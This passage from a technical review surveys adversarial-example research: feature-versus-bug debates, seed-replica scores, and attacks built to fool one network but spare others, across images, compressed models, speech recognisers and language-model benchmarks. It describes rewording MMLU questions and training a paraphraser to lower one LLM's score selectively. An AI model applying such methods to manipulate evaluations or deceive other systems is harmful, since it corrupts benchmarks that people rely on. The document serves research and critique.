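Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so networks would remain vulnerable even if better training removed every bug. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of the five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

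Nakkiran agrees that ordinary PGD finds features, but concludes that bugs are also abundant if one looks for them. The remaining dispute is over Ilyas's definition of a non-robust feature, which Nakkiran calls "vacuous" because every dataset satisfies it. Given any robust feature, one can write another function that has the same values on real data but changes sharply very close to that data, and this function counts as a useful, non-robust feature.

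Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits artificial cases, such as a useful robust feature added to a useless fragile one. They argue that training on relabelled images rules out such cases as the explanation for their results. An attack on that combination would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the relabelled images would do badly on ordinary photographs. This is a good answer for the features that ordinary attacks reverse, but it relies on the experiment rather than the formal definition to identify which features matter.

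### A score based on seed replicas

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many of the examples from an ordinary attack exploit features of the data. They call the rest adversarial bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four seed replicas and averaged the replicas' output probabilities. Their score compares this average before and after the attack:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average JS between real images of the two classes}}$$

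Here $\tilde f$ is the replicas' average output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the replicas' output as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the target class would, and a score near 0 means their output hardly changed.

They attacked ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored only the successful examples. The table gives the share with scores below 0.05 for three methods of training:

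| Size limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

With ordinary training, the share of successful adversarial examples that have low scores falls steeply as the limit rises, but the number of low-scoring examples rises at first. At 1/255, the attack lowered the network's accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%, so it succeeded on roughly 28% of test images, and about half of those examples had low scores. At 3/255, it succeeded on about 90% of test images, and about a third of those examples had low scores. Low-scoring examples therefore rose from about 14% of all test images to about 29%, then fell to 10% at 5/255.

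The near-zero share of selective examples at 8/255 also applies only to ordinary PGD. Nakkiran made them for 98.6% of images at the same limit, but an attack that isn't designed to find them rarely does. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive patterns shape the loss throughout training and so dominate the gradients that the attack follows.

**Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them, whereas ordinary training looks only for weights with a low loss. In the table, SAM greatly reduced the share of low-scoring examples. It also made the network slightly more robust, raising accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%.

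Crawford and colleagues then measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool a network when the perturbation's direction came from the replicas rather than the network itself. The average $L_2$ norm was 0.38 for both ordinary and SAM training, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. They conclude that SAM protects against adversarial bugs but leaves a network just as dependent on fragile features. The results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the share of scores below 0.05 at 3/255 fell from 22.3% to 0.0%.

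SAM may also make the replicas more alike, which could account for part of the effect. The four replicas used for the score were trained in the same way as the attacked network, so they were SAM networks too. Somepalli and colleagues found that an optimiser of this kind made decision boundaries more repeatable from one run to the next. If replicas are more alike, a given perturbation will affect them more and its score will rise, even if the attacked network has lost no weaknesses. The gain in accuracy shows that some weaknesses did disappear, but not how much of the change in scores their disappearance explains.

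Crawford and colleagues report that adversarial training protects against both sorts of example until the perturbation becomes large, but the comparison depends on the perturbation limit. At 5/255, low-scoring examples made up about 3% of all test images for the adversarially trained network and 10% for the ordinary one. At 8/255, the figures were about 7% and 0.1%. The adversarially trained network needs a perturbation about four times as large to reverse its shared features, so 8/255 is still small for it, whereas the ordinary network's replicas respond to perturbations well below that limit.

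### Does the score assume its conclusion?

Crawford and colleagues explicitly assume that a perturbation that greatly changes the replicas' output has manipulated features of the data. Under that assumption, a finding that "bugs don't transfer" follows from the definition. The score can measure how often an attack affects replicas, but explaining why requires separate evidence.

The trend with size has a simpler explanation than the one Crawford and colleagues give, which is that the attacker switches from bugs to features at larger sizes. In the linear model, a perturbation against one network's weights also fools its replica if it is long enough, so lengthening the perturbation would produce the same change in the score without any switch.

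Softmax probabilities make the change look more abrupt than it is. If a replica's logit for the correct class exceeds that of the only other class by 12, and a perturbation halves the gap to 6, the probability of the correct class falls only from 0.99999 to 0.9975. If JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as is usual, and clean images of the two classes are nearly 1 apart, the score is about 0.035. The perturbation would be classed as not changing the data's features, even though it had moved the image halfway to the replica's decision boundary, as measured in logits.

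Crawford and colleagues offer two checks that don't depend on this assumption. One is the relabelled training, where selective examples taught new networks almost nothing. The other uses the random changes that networks see during training, which here were flips, crops, rotations of up to 2° and slight colour changes. A feature that a network learned under these changes should survive them, so they applied the same changes to finished adversarial examples:

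| Examples, with a limit of 16/255 | Target label before | Target label after | True label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Made with Nakkiran's loss | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

This is strong evidence that the selective examples differ in kind from ordinary ones of the same size. Crawford and colleagues also plotted the attacked network's loss around a few examples and found that low-scoring ones were in much narrower dips. An ordinary attack can push far into the region where the network gives the target label, while one that must avoid fooling the replicas seems to end up in a small pocket.

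However, both checks compare extremes. They used examples made at a large size limit with a loss designed to avoid transfer. They did not use the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD finds at 1/255, which might be fragile only because they have barely crossed a boundary. A better test would match the two groups for size and for the attacked network's confidence, and check whether the score still predicts which examples survive a crop or a rotation. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, and they warn that the score will work poorly where training runs vary a lot.

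### Why did Khan's selective examples disturb a third network?

Nakkiran's selective examples almost never fooled a new network, but those of Khan and colleagues affected a third network slightly more than ordinary examples did. The most important difference is probably that Khan's attack protected one network, while Nakkiran's protected ten.

The linear model shows why the number matters. Let every pair of networks have correlation $\rho$, and let the attack hold the scores of $m$ protected networks fixed. The shortest such perturbation pushes against

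$$w_A - \frac{\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i$$

For each unit by which the attacked network's score falls, the score of a new replica falls by

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + m\rho}$$

| Correlation | No protected network | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

A single protected network gives a poor estimate of what the replicas share, because its weights also contain its own quirks. Averaging ten networks mostly cancels these quirks. With ten protected networks, the effect on a new one is at most an eleventh of the effect on the attacked network, whatever the correlation. He and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the shared direction from nine networks. The remaining perturbation fooled five new replicas hardly more often than it fooled the original nine.

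The model still predicts that protecting one network should help a third one a little, but Khan and colleagues found the opposite. Their selective attack may have pushed the attacked network further than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack does, because its loss rewarded full confidence in the wrong label, while the ordinary attack stops soon after crossing the decision boundary. At a correlation of 0.14, lowering the attacked network's score by 14% more would cancel the benefit of protecting one network.

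The ordinary attacks used as baselines also differed. Nakkiran's used its full allowance of 8/255 and transferred 52.1% of the time, so there was a lot of transfer to remove. Khan's looked for the smallest change, and the third network already classified most of its examples correctly. Nakkiran also counted how often the new network gave the target label, while Khan and colleagues averaged its probability for the true label, which can fall without the network making a mistake. The two results are therefore compatible, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation by varying only the number of protected networks.

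### Do shared features depend on how a network learns?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They used Ilyas's method to make images that contained only the non-robust features of a supervised network (one trained with labels). They then trained new networks on these images in four ways. One was supervised, and the other three used no labels but had the network match two altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal representation and divided the accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

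On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well among three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised network and a contrastive one, even though both were ResNet-50s.

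The transfer result shows that the data alone don't determine which weaknesses networks share. The training objective also matters, and in this experiment it mattered more than the architecture. Seed replicas have the same data, objective and architecture, so their shared weaknesses don't show which of these is responsible.

The claim that non-robust features aren't "real" is weaker. A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is a real pattern in labelled data, even if training without labels doesn't reward a network for learning it. Li and colleagues may also have lowered the scores by starting at least some of the images from random noise. When Ilyas and colleagues started from noise, an ordinary supervised network trained on the resulting non-robust images reached only 45.6% accuracy, compared with 87.7% when they started from photographs.

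Li and colleagues also found that images containing only robust features didn't make new networks reliably robust, and inferred that some vulnerability must come from the network rather than the data. Crawford and colleagues tested whether adversarial bugs could explain this vulnerability. They trained an ordinary network on such images, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Only 6.4% of the successful examples scored below 0.05. They interpreted this to mean that the ordinary network had rebuilt non-robust features from supposedly robust images. At the least, its replicas shared most of its weaknesses.

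### Superposition

Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that an attacker could exploit this overlap, and that it might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 raises the target by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, although each contributes only 0.005.

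Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by training a second network to break the ResNet's activations into separate features. The second network did this more accurately for robust ResNets, which suggests that their features overlapped less. In the last group of layers, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

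For networks that differ only in their random seed, the most relevant evidence comes from a synthetic task by Stevinson and colleagues. In that task, 5% of attacks transferred when features occurred independently, 33% when they occurred in linked pairs, and 98% when one overall pattern linked them all. In networks with enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

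On this account, shared and unshared weaknesses can have the same mechanism. Overlap between features makes a network vulnerable, and replicas share the vulnerability to the extent that the data determine which features overlap. This is a problem for Crawford's assumption, because a perturbation could transfer by exploiting an arrangement of features that the networks share, without adding any pattern that predicts the target class. The synthetic task doesn't fully separate these possibilities, because evidence for one class in linked data also partly predicts another.

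The account is less convincing for ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and compared the overlap between class directions with the effect of real attacks on each class. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions. It was only 0.16 when the layer had ten, one for each class, although the pattern of overlap was still similar from seed to seed, with a correlation of 0.80. Without a narrow layer, the correlation between overlap and the effect of attacks was 0.14 under light weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It rose to 0.79 only when the penalty was strong enough to compress the representation into about eight dimensions.

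## Can an attacker choose which networks to fool without access to all of them?

An attacker can often fool one network and spare another without having both sets of weights, but succeeds less often with less access. With two seed replicas, an attacker who knows nothing about either one's weights cannot fool the first and spare the second more than 25% of the time.

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested selective attacks at several levels of access. They imagine a dishonest maker of self-driving cars that plants altered objects on the road to confuse a rival's cars but not its own.

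### A loss that rewards both outcomes

For a network $f$ with logits $Z$ and an image whose true label is $y$, they use the loss

$$L(f, x, y) = -Z(x)_y + \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{Z(x)_j}$$

This is the logarithm of the odds that the network gives against the correct label. It is zero when the correct label has probability 0.5, and it rises as the network becomes more wrong. The attack then looks for a perturbation that makes the following sum as large as possible:

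$$L^* = \sum_{\text{attacked}} \lambda_i L(f_i, x, y) \; - \sum_{\text{protected}} \lambda_j L(f_j, x, y)$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each network counts. Wang and colleagues maximise the sum with an iterated version of FGSM.

The losses that Khan and Nakkiran used level off once a protected network is confident in the true label. This loss has no lower bound, so the attack keeps making the protected network more confident after it is already safe. In the earlier example of two linear classifiers with a correlation of 0.8, equal weights move the input in the direction opposite to $w_A - w_B$. Fooling A then takes a perturbation of length 3.16 and doubles B's score, whereas fooling A while keeping B's score fixed takes a length of only 1.67. An attacker with a tight size limit would do better to give the protected network less weight.

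Wang and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind, Nakkiran's, but Kwon's friend-safe attacks had already combined the two aims. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a 2019 version for face recognition that sums the losses for the friendly and enemy networks and a penalty for distortion.

### Results with and without the protected network's weights

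The experiments used three architectures, ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet121. The table shows how often attacks on ResNet50 fooled it and how often they fooled VGG16, which the attacks were meant to spare. In every row the attacker has ResNet50's weights.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet50 fooled | CIFAR-10: VGG16 fooled | ImageNet: ResNet50 fooled | ImageNet: VGG16 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no protection | 99.61% | 74.78% | 99.87% | 50.28% |
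| Selective, with VGG16's weights | 99.55% | 1.24% | 99.63% | 0.58% |
| Selective, with a VGG16 shadow network | 99.44% | 5.75% | 99.28% | 26.34% |
| Selective, with VGG11 and VGG19 shadows | 99.36% | 20.03% | 99.43% | 32.86% |
| Selective, with a VGG19 shadow only | 99.53% | 30.74% | 99.64% | 37.73% |
| Selective, with a VGG11 shadow only | 99.48% | 41.82% | 95.50% | 39.92% |

When the attacker has the weights of both the target and the protected networks, protection is nearly perfect and barely reduces the attack's success against the target. On CIFAR-10, adding DenseNet121 as a second protected network lowered the success rate against ResNet50 only to 98.36%, and each protected network was wrong less than 2% of the time.

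The attack could also fool an adversarially trained network without fooling an ordinary one of the same architecture. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, it fooled the adversarially trained version 98.31% of the time and the ordinary one 0.05% of the time, down from 18.25% when the attack didn't try to protect the ordinary one. Adding this protection reduced success against the adversarially trained network more for VGG16 on ImageNet, from 97.30% to 73.04%.

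An attacker without VGG16's weights has to protect a shadow network instead and hope that the protection carries over to VGG16. It mostly did on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a shadow with VGG16's architecture only halved the damage, and one with a different architecture from the same family reduced it much less. Two shadows together protected better than either alone, as one would expect if averaging cancels some of what is specific to each shadow.

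The grey-box figures for VGG16 shadows are probably too favourable. To make each shadow, Wang and colleagues reset the final layer's weights and retrained the network for 100 passes through the data. The shadow therefore started with most of the original's weights, which a grey-box attacker doesn't have.

Some evidence suggests that copies made this way keep the original's particular weaknesses. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) designed adversarial examples to identify stolen copies of a network. They could still identify copies after resetting one late layer and retraining either that layer or the whole network. The VGG11 and VGG19 shadows avoid this problem because their weights can't come from a VGG16, but they also have different architectures. An independently trained VGG16 shadow would probably give a result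 somewhere between those of the copied VGG16 and the VGG11 and VGG19 shadows.

Wang and colleagues also set a generous size limit of 32 levels out of 255, four times the usual 8, because they wanted ordinary attacks to transfer well and so make protection a harder test. A larger limit can make a selective example easier to find, but never harder, for someone with all the weights, so success at 32 doesn't guarantee success at 8.

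It also matters which network's weights the attacker has. The dishonest car maker has the weights of its own network, which it wants to protect, but not those of the rival network it wants to fool. The grey-box experiments instead assume that the attacker has the weights of the network it wants to fool and lacks those of the one it wants to protect.

### Predicting which networks a perturbation will fool

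Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on perturbations for an attacker who can only query the two networks. They used ResNet50, a third network whose weights the attacker has, to make many ordinary adversarial examples. They sent each example to the attacked network, DenseNet121, and the protected one, VGG16, and recorded whether it fooled both, neither, only DenseNet121 or only VGG16. They then trained the classifier, a ResNet18, to predict this outcome from the perturbation alone.

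Separate classifiers trained for each image class correctly predicted the outcome for new perturbations about 91% of the time. A single classifier for all classes was correct about 75% of the time, and guessing would be correct 25% of the time. So a perturbation contains a good deal of information about which of these networks it will fool.

To attack a new image, they first make an ordinary perturbation $\delta$ with ResNet50. If the classifier predicts that $\delta$ will fool only the attacked network, they use it. Otherwise they attack the classifier, which takes $\delta$ as input, by adding a second perturbation to $\delta$ that changes the prediction to the desired outcome. They check the result by querying both networks and repeat the process if it fails. With $n$ networks the classifier needs $2^n$ outcomes, so the method quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

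The results below are averages over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the first ten of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Attacked network fooled, before and after | Protected network fooled, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% → 53% | 79% → 15% |
| ImageNet | 55% → 51% | 55% → 20% |

"Before" refers to the ordinary perturbation from ResNet50. For individual classes, the protected network was still fooled between 12% and 25% of the time. These figures only bound the share of images that fooled one network but not the other, which must lie between 38% and 53% on CIFAR-10 and between 30% and 51% on ImageNet.

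All these pairs of networks differ in architecture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their grey-box method will perform poorly when the attacked and protected networks share a training algorithm and settings, as seed replicas do.

### A 25% limit for seed replicas

A short calculation shows how severe the difficulty is. Suppose an attacker knows how the owners trained replicas A and B but nothing about their weights, and has to settle on one altered image in advance. Let $p$ be the probability that this image fools a randomly seeded replica. The two seeds are independent, so the probability that the image fools A and spares B is

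$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

with the maximum at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Nothing in the attacker's knowledge distinguishes A from B, so the image is just as likely to fool B and spare A. Training shadow networks can help the attacker find an image with $p$ close to one half, but no number of them can raise the limit. Demanding a particular wrong label doesn't help either, since that only makes fooling A less likely.

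On average, ordinary adversarial examples have far less than a 25% chance of fooling one replica but not another. If $p_i$ is the share of replicas that example $i$ fools, and $m$ is the average of $p_i$, this average chance is $m(1-m)$ minus the variance of $p_i$. Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 examples had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which gives about 3%. Their MNIST examples give about 4%. An example that fools nearly every replica, or hardly any, will rarely fool one but not another.

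For larger groups the limit is lower. The chance of fooling $k$ chosen replicas and sparing $r$ others is $p^k(1-p)^r$, which is largest when $p = k/(k+r)$. With four replicas, it is at most 10.5% for fooling one and sparing three, and at most 6.25% for fooling two and sparing two. Khan and colleagues, who had access to all the weights, found an example for every such pattern on every image they tried.

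The limit doesn't apply to networks that differ in architecture or training method. An image may fool most ResNets but few VGGs, and an attacker could find such an image using shadow networks of both kinds. Even knowing whether a network has a defence can help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) compared nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers and found that they worked better when the shadow and target networks both had a defence or both lacked one. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, undefended shadows reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended shadow did. Against defended networks, the advantage of matching was about 5 points.

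### What removes the limit?

An attacker who has A's weights can make sure that the image fools A. The chance of success is then the chance that the image doesn't fool a random replica, which can be close to 1 if the perturbation relies on quirks of A. Having only B's weights also helps, because the attacker can look for a perturbation that fools replicas in general but not B.

The linear model gives the cost of each. Let all replicas have a margin of 1 and the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, and let the attacker train enough shadow networks to find the average weight vector almost exactly. The table gives the shortest perturbation that fools A and leaves B's score where it was:

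| Weights the attacker has | Formula | Length at $\rho = 0.14$ | Length at $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Attacked network only | $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ | 1.08 | 2.24 |
| Protected network only | $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ | 2.88 | 2.50 |

An attacker who has only A's weights removes the average direction from the push and uses what is left. If replicas have little in common, this barely weakens the attack on A. An attacker who has only B's weights has to rely on the average direction, which is a weak way to attack A when replicas have little in common. The car maker's task is therefore harder than the one in the grey-box experiments, at least if its rival uses the same kind of network.

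Queries also remove the limit, because they let the attacker discard failures. Suppose an attacker can query A but not B, and tries images that each fool only 5% of replicas. Finding one that fools A takes about 20 attempts on average, and that image has a 95% chance of not fooling B. An attacker who can query both networks can keep trying until one image gives the desired pair of answers. At the 3% rate for ordinary CIFAR-10 examples, about a hundred independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Using different photographs would help keep the attempts independent, because Katzir and Elovici found that examples made from the same photograph tend to transfer to similar shares of replicas.

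A guided search can need far fewer queries, at least when the attacker has no network to avoid fooling. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 shadow networks and adjusted their weights after each output from the target. Its targeted attacks on unseen networks took three queries on average.

Fenaux and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of game theory. An attacker who has the network's weights or can query it moves after the defender and can respond to the network the defender trained. If the attacker can only use transfer, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

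### Compressed and stolen copies

Later experiments on selective attacks with limited access mostly concern a network and a copy derived from it. Phones, for example, often run a compressed version of a network whose weights are rounded from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, while engineers test inputs on the original. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, made images that fool the compressed copy but not the original. Their attack raises the original's probability for the true label minus the copy's, using 20 steps of PGD and the usual limit of 8/255. They tested it on ImageNet with three architectures:

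| Attack | Copy fooled and original correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD on the copy | 30.2–50.9% |
| Selective, with both networks' weights | 92.3–97.0% |
| Selective, with the copy's weights only | 71.1–96.2% |
| Selective, with neither network's weights | 30.3–77.2% |

Hao and colleagues trained a stand-in for the original to imitate the copy's answers when the attacker had only the copy, and trained stand-ins for both when the attacker had neither. The last row exceeds 25%, but the original and the copy aren't seed replicas. Compression generally made the copy more fragile than the original, so one fixed image can favour the attacker. Where possible, the stand-ins also started from the same public pretrained weights as the originals, so they may have shared much more with them than an outsider's networks would.

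Adversarial training made this attack much less effective. With full access to a robust ResNet50 and its compressed copy, ordinary PGD separated the two on 10.5% of images. The best setting of the selective attack raised that by about 10 percentage points.

*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses only queries to find images on which a network and its compressed copy disagree. Its tool adds noise to an image, blurs it or changes random pixels, and keeps a change if it widens the gap between the two networks' highest probabilities or produces outputs unlike any seen before. Across 21 pairs of networks, the tool succeeded for every starting image, with an average of 25 queries. On MNIST, only about 19 of 10,000 ordinary adversarial examples made such pairs disagree. But the tool counts any disagreement as a success,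 so the user can't choose which network fails, and it does not require the change to be small.

The stolen copies that Lukas and colleagues wanted to identify are less closely related to the original. A thief trains a new network on the original's answers, and the owner never sees its weights. The owner therefore needs images that fool the original and its copies in the same way but don't fool independently trained networks. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 networks of each kind and searched for images with a high value of

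$$p_{\text{copies}} \, (1 - p_{\text{independent}})$$

where each $p$ is the share of networks that give the original's wrong label. This has the same form as $p(1-p)$, but the two probabilities can differ, so 25% is no longer the limit. On new networks, examples with a size limit of 0.01 scored 0.49, because they fooled 85% of copies and 42% of independent networks. At a limit of 0.15 they fooled 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. Nakkiran's examples spared unseen replicas far more reliably, but they had to fool only one network with known weights. An example that must also work on unseen copies can't rely as much on that network's quirks.

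An attacker can make even copies of a network with identical weights disagree. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, ran the same network with different software libraries for matrix arithmetic, which add numbers in different orders and so round them slightly differently. They found valid 8-bit images that the network labeled differently on each library. Their search assigns each library its own target label, and the competing gradients keep the image near a decision boundary, where a rounding error can change the label. The search requires the network's weights and the ability to run every library. Möller and colleagues expect attacks without that access to be much harder, but warn against relying on secrecy because attackers usually know which libraries are in use.

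## Do speech and language models show the same pattern?

Selective attacks also work on language models, but there is much less evidence about seed replicas than for image classifiers. In the main seed-only test on speech recognition, no attack aimed at a chosen phrase transferred. Nobody seems to have published such a test for language models trained from scratch with different seeds.

Transfer is also harder to define for these systems. A digit classifier has only nine possible wrong labels for each image, whereas a speech recogniser can output any sentence. Requiring a second system to give the same wrong answer is therefore a much stricter test for speech.

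### Rewording exam questions

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina et al., 2025) tested whether rewording a benchmark could lower one language model's score without lowering the scores of others. The experiments used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The attacker could change the question and the instructions, but not the four answer options.

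Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the attacker tries different edits and keeps those that make the attacked model less likely to choose the correct option. Dubrovsky and colleagues used two existing methods. BAE replaces words with alternatives suggested by another language model, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters, as typos do. Automatic filters reject edits that alter the meaning or grammar too much.

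To make the attacks selective, they added another filter. For a question with correct answer $y$, it accepts a reworded version $Q'$ only if

$$M_{\text{attacked}}(Q') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad M_i(Q') = y \;\text{ for every protected model } i$$

A selective image must meet the same requirement. But the image attacks of Khan and Nakkiran used a loss that steered the search towards protecting the other networks, while this filter can only discard edits that fail. Kwon's group had published selective attacks on images years before Dubrovsky and colleagues formulated the problem of selectivity, which they believed they were the first to do.

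These are the accuracies when they attacked Mistral-7B with BAE:

| Model | Original questions | Ordinary attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (attacked) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2-7B (protected) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (protected) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The filter rejects any rewording that makes the protected models fail, which largely guarantees that their scores hold steady. It can also explain why Llama improved, because if Llama got the original question wrong, the filter accepts only rewordings that Llama gets right. Mistral's loss of 0.13 is the informative result. It amounts to about 37 of the roughly 168 questions Mistral had answered correctly, so for most questions the search found no selective rewording, unlike Khan's searches on digits.

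As a side effect, the filter helps exclude rewordings that change which answer is correct. If two other models still choose the original answer, it is probably still correct.

The selective attack also affected models from the same family differently. Qwen2-7B fell from 0.74 to 0.58 while Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.58 to 0.62, which reversed their ranking. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.59 to 0.48, while Llama-3.2-1B barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46.

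Some of the larger reported changes are unreliable. Seven of the 18 accuracies for selective attacks on the three main models come from college chemistry questions alone. For six of those seven, Dubrovsky and colleagues calculated the change by comparing the chemistry accuracy with the model's score on all subjects. Qwen2-7B's apparent fall from 0.74 to 0.38 under DeepWordBug may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of chemistry. In the same test, the protected Llama model appears to lose 0.29 in accuracy, which the filter should have prevented.

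### Training a model to write the rewordings

In another experiment, a language model wrote five paraphrases of each question. Dubrovsky and colleagues scored each paraphrase on two equally weighted criteria: whether the attacked model answered incorrectly, and whether the protected models kept their original answers. They then trained the paraphraser on the results and repeated the process up to three times. The better training method was direct preference optimisation, which used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring paraphrases to make the model more likely to write the high-scoring ones.

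| Model | Original questions | Untrained paraphraser | After two rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (attacked) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B (protected) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (protected) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

A third round lowered Qwen's score to 0.71, a total loss of 0.10. (The appendix names the attacked model as Qwen3-8B instead.) The untrained paraphraser hurt all three models about equally, so training added some selectivity. Dubrovsky and colleagues write that the protected models changed by no more than 0.02, but their results show that Llama lost 0.04. After two rounds, Qwen had lost only 0.05 more than Llama, or about 14 questions. In their first experiment, they called an attack selective only if the gap exceeded 0.10.

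They also trained the paraphraser to raise Qwen's score. It rose from 0.81 to 0.86, but Llama's fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Even after training, the attacker generates several paraphrases of each question, tests them on all three models and picks the best. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the paraphraser can predict which wording will fool only Qwen. That would require it to write such paraphrases for new questions without testing them on the models. Dubrovsky and colleagues also didn't test whether their paraphrases would fool a model that wasn't used in the search.

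Qwen, Mistral and Llama also differ in training data, design and how they divide text into units. Any of these differences could make a wording hard for one model and easy for another, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a random seed.

### Speech systems that differ only in their seed

In *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, with the same data and settings but different seeds. They then took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them so that one copy would output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door".

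An audio version of the Carlini-Wagner attack produced 17,243 successful examples for 11 phrases. When each was played to eight copies of the model with different seeds, no copy output the chosen phrase or ranked it among its ten most likely transcriptions. None of the 239,968 examples made with PGD transferred either. These totals exaggerate the amount of evidence, because all the examples come from the same 98 recordings, but the result is still very consistent.

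The examples also failed on a copy trained with the same seed as the attacked model. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small numerical differences between runs on graphics cards. Summers and Dinneen showed that training can magnify such differences in image classifiers.

Attacks did sometimes transfer when the target sentence was very close to the correct one. Abdullah and colleagues used the source system's second and third most likely transcriptions as targets. For "Mary had a little lamb", such a target might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

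| Target sentence | Transfer with low distortion | Transfer with high distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcription | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcription | 3.0% | 31% |

As with images, larger changes transferred more often. But the results differed greatly from those for image classifiers, where about half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples transferred with the chosen label.

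Part of the difference comes from having to get a whole sentence right. Suppose each character of the chosen phrase has a 90% chance of transferring, independently of the rest. "Open the door" has 13 characters, including spaces, so the whole phrase would transfer 25% of the time. "Transfer money to my account" has 28 and would transfer only 5% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, though. If characters do transfer independently, failing on all 98 recordings with "open the door" suggests that each character's chance was below about 76%.

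These examples may not count as selective. Abdullah and colleagues checked whether the other copies output the attacker's phrase, but they don't report whether those copies still transcribed the recording correctly. Each copy might have transcribed an altered recording as a different wrong sentence.

### Why did the speech attacks fail to transfer?

To find the cause, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, built a much simpler recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine. It had about 250,000 weights, compared with millions in DeepSpeech. They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed, and measured how often an attack on one made another output the chosen digit. They then changed one part of the system at a time and retrained it:

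| System | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
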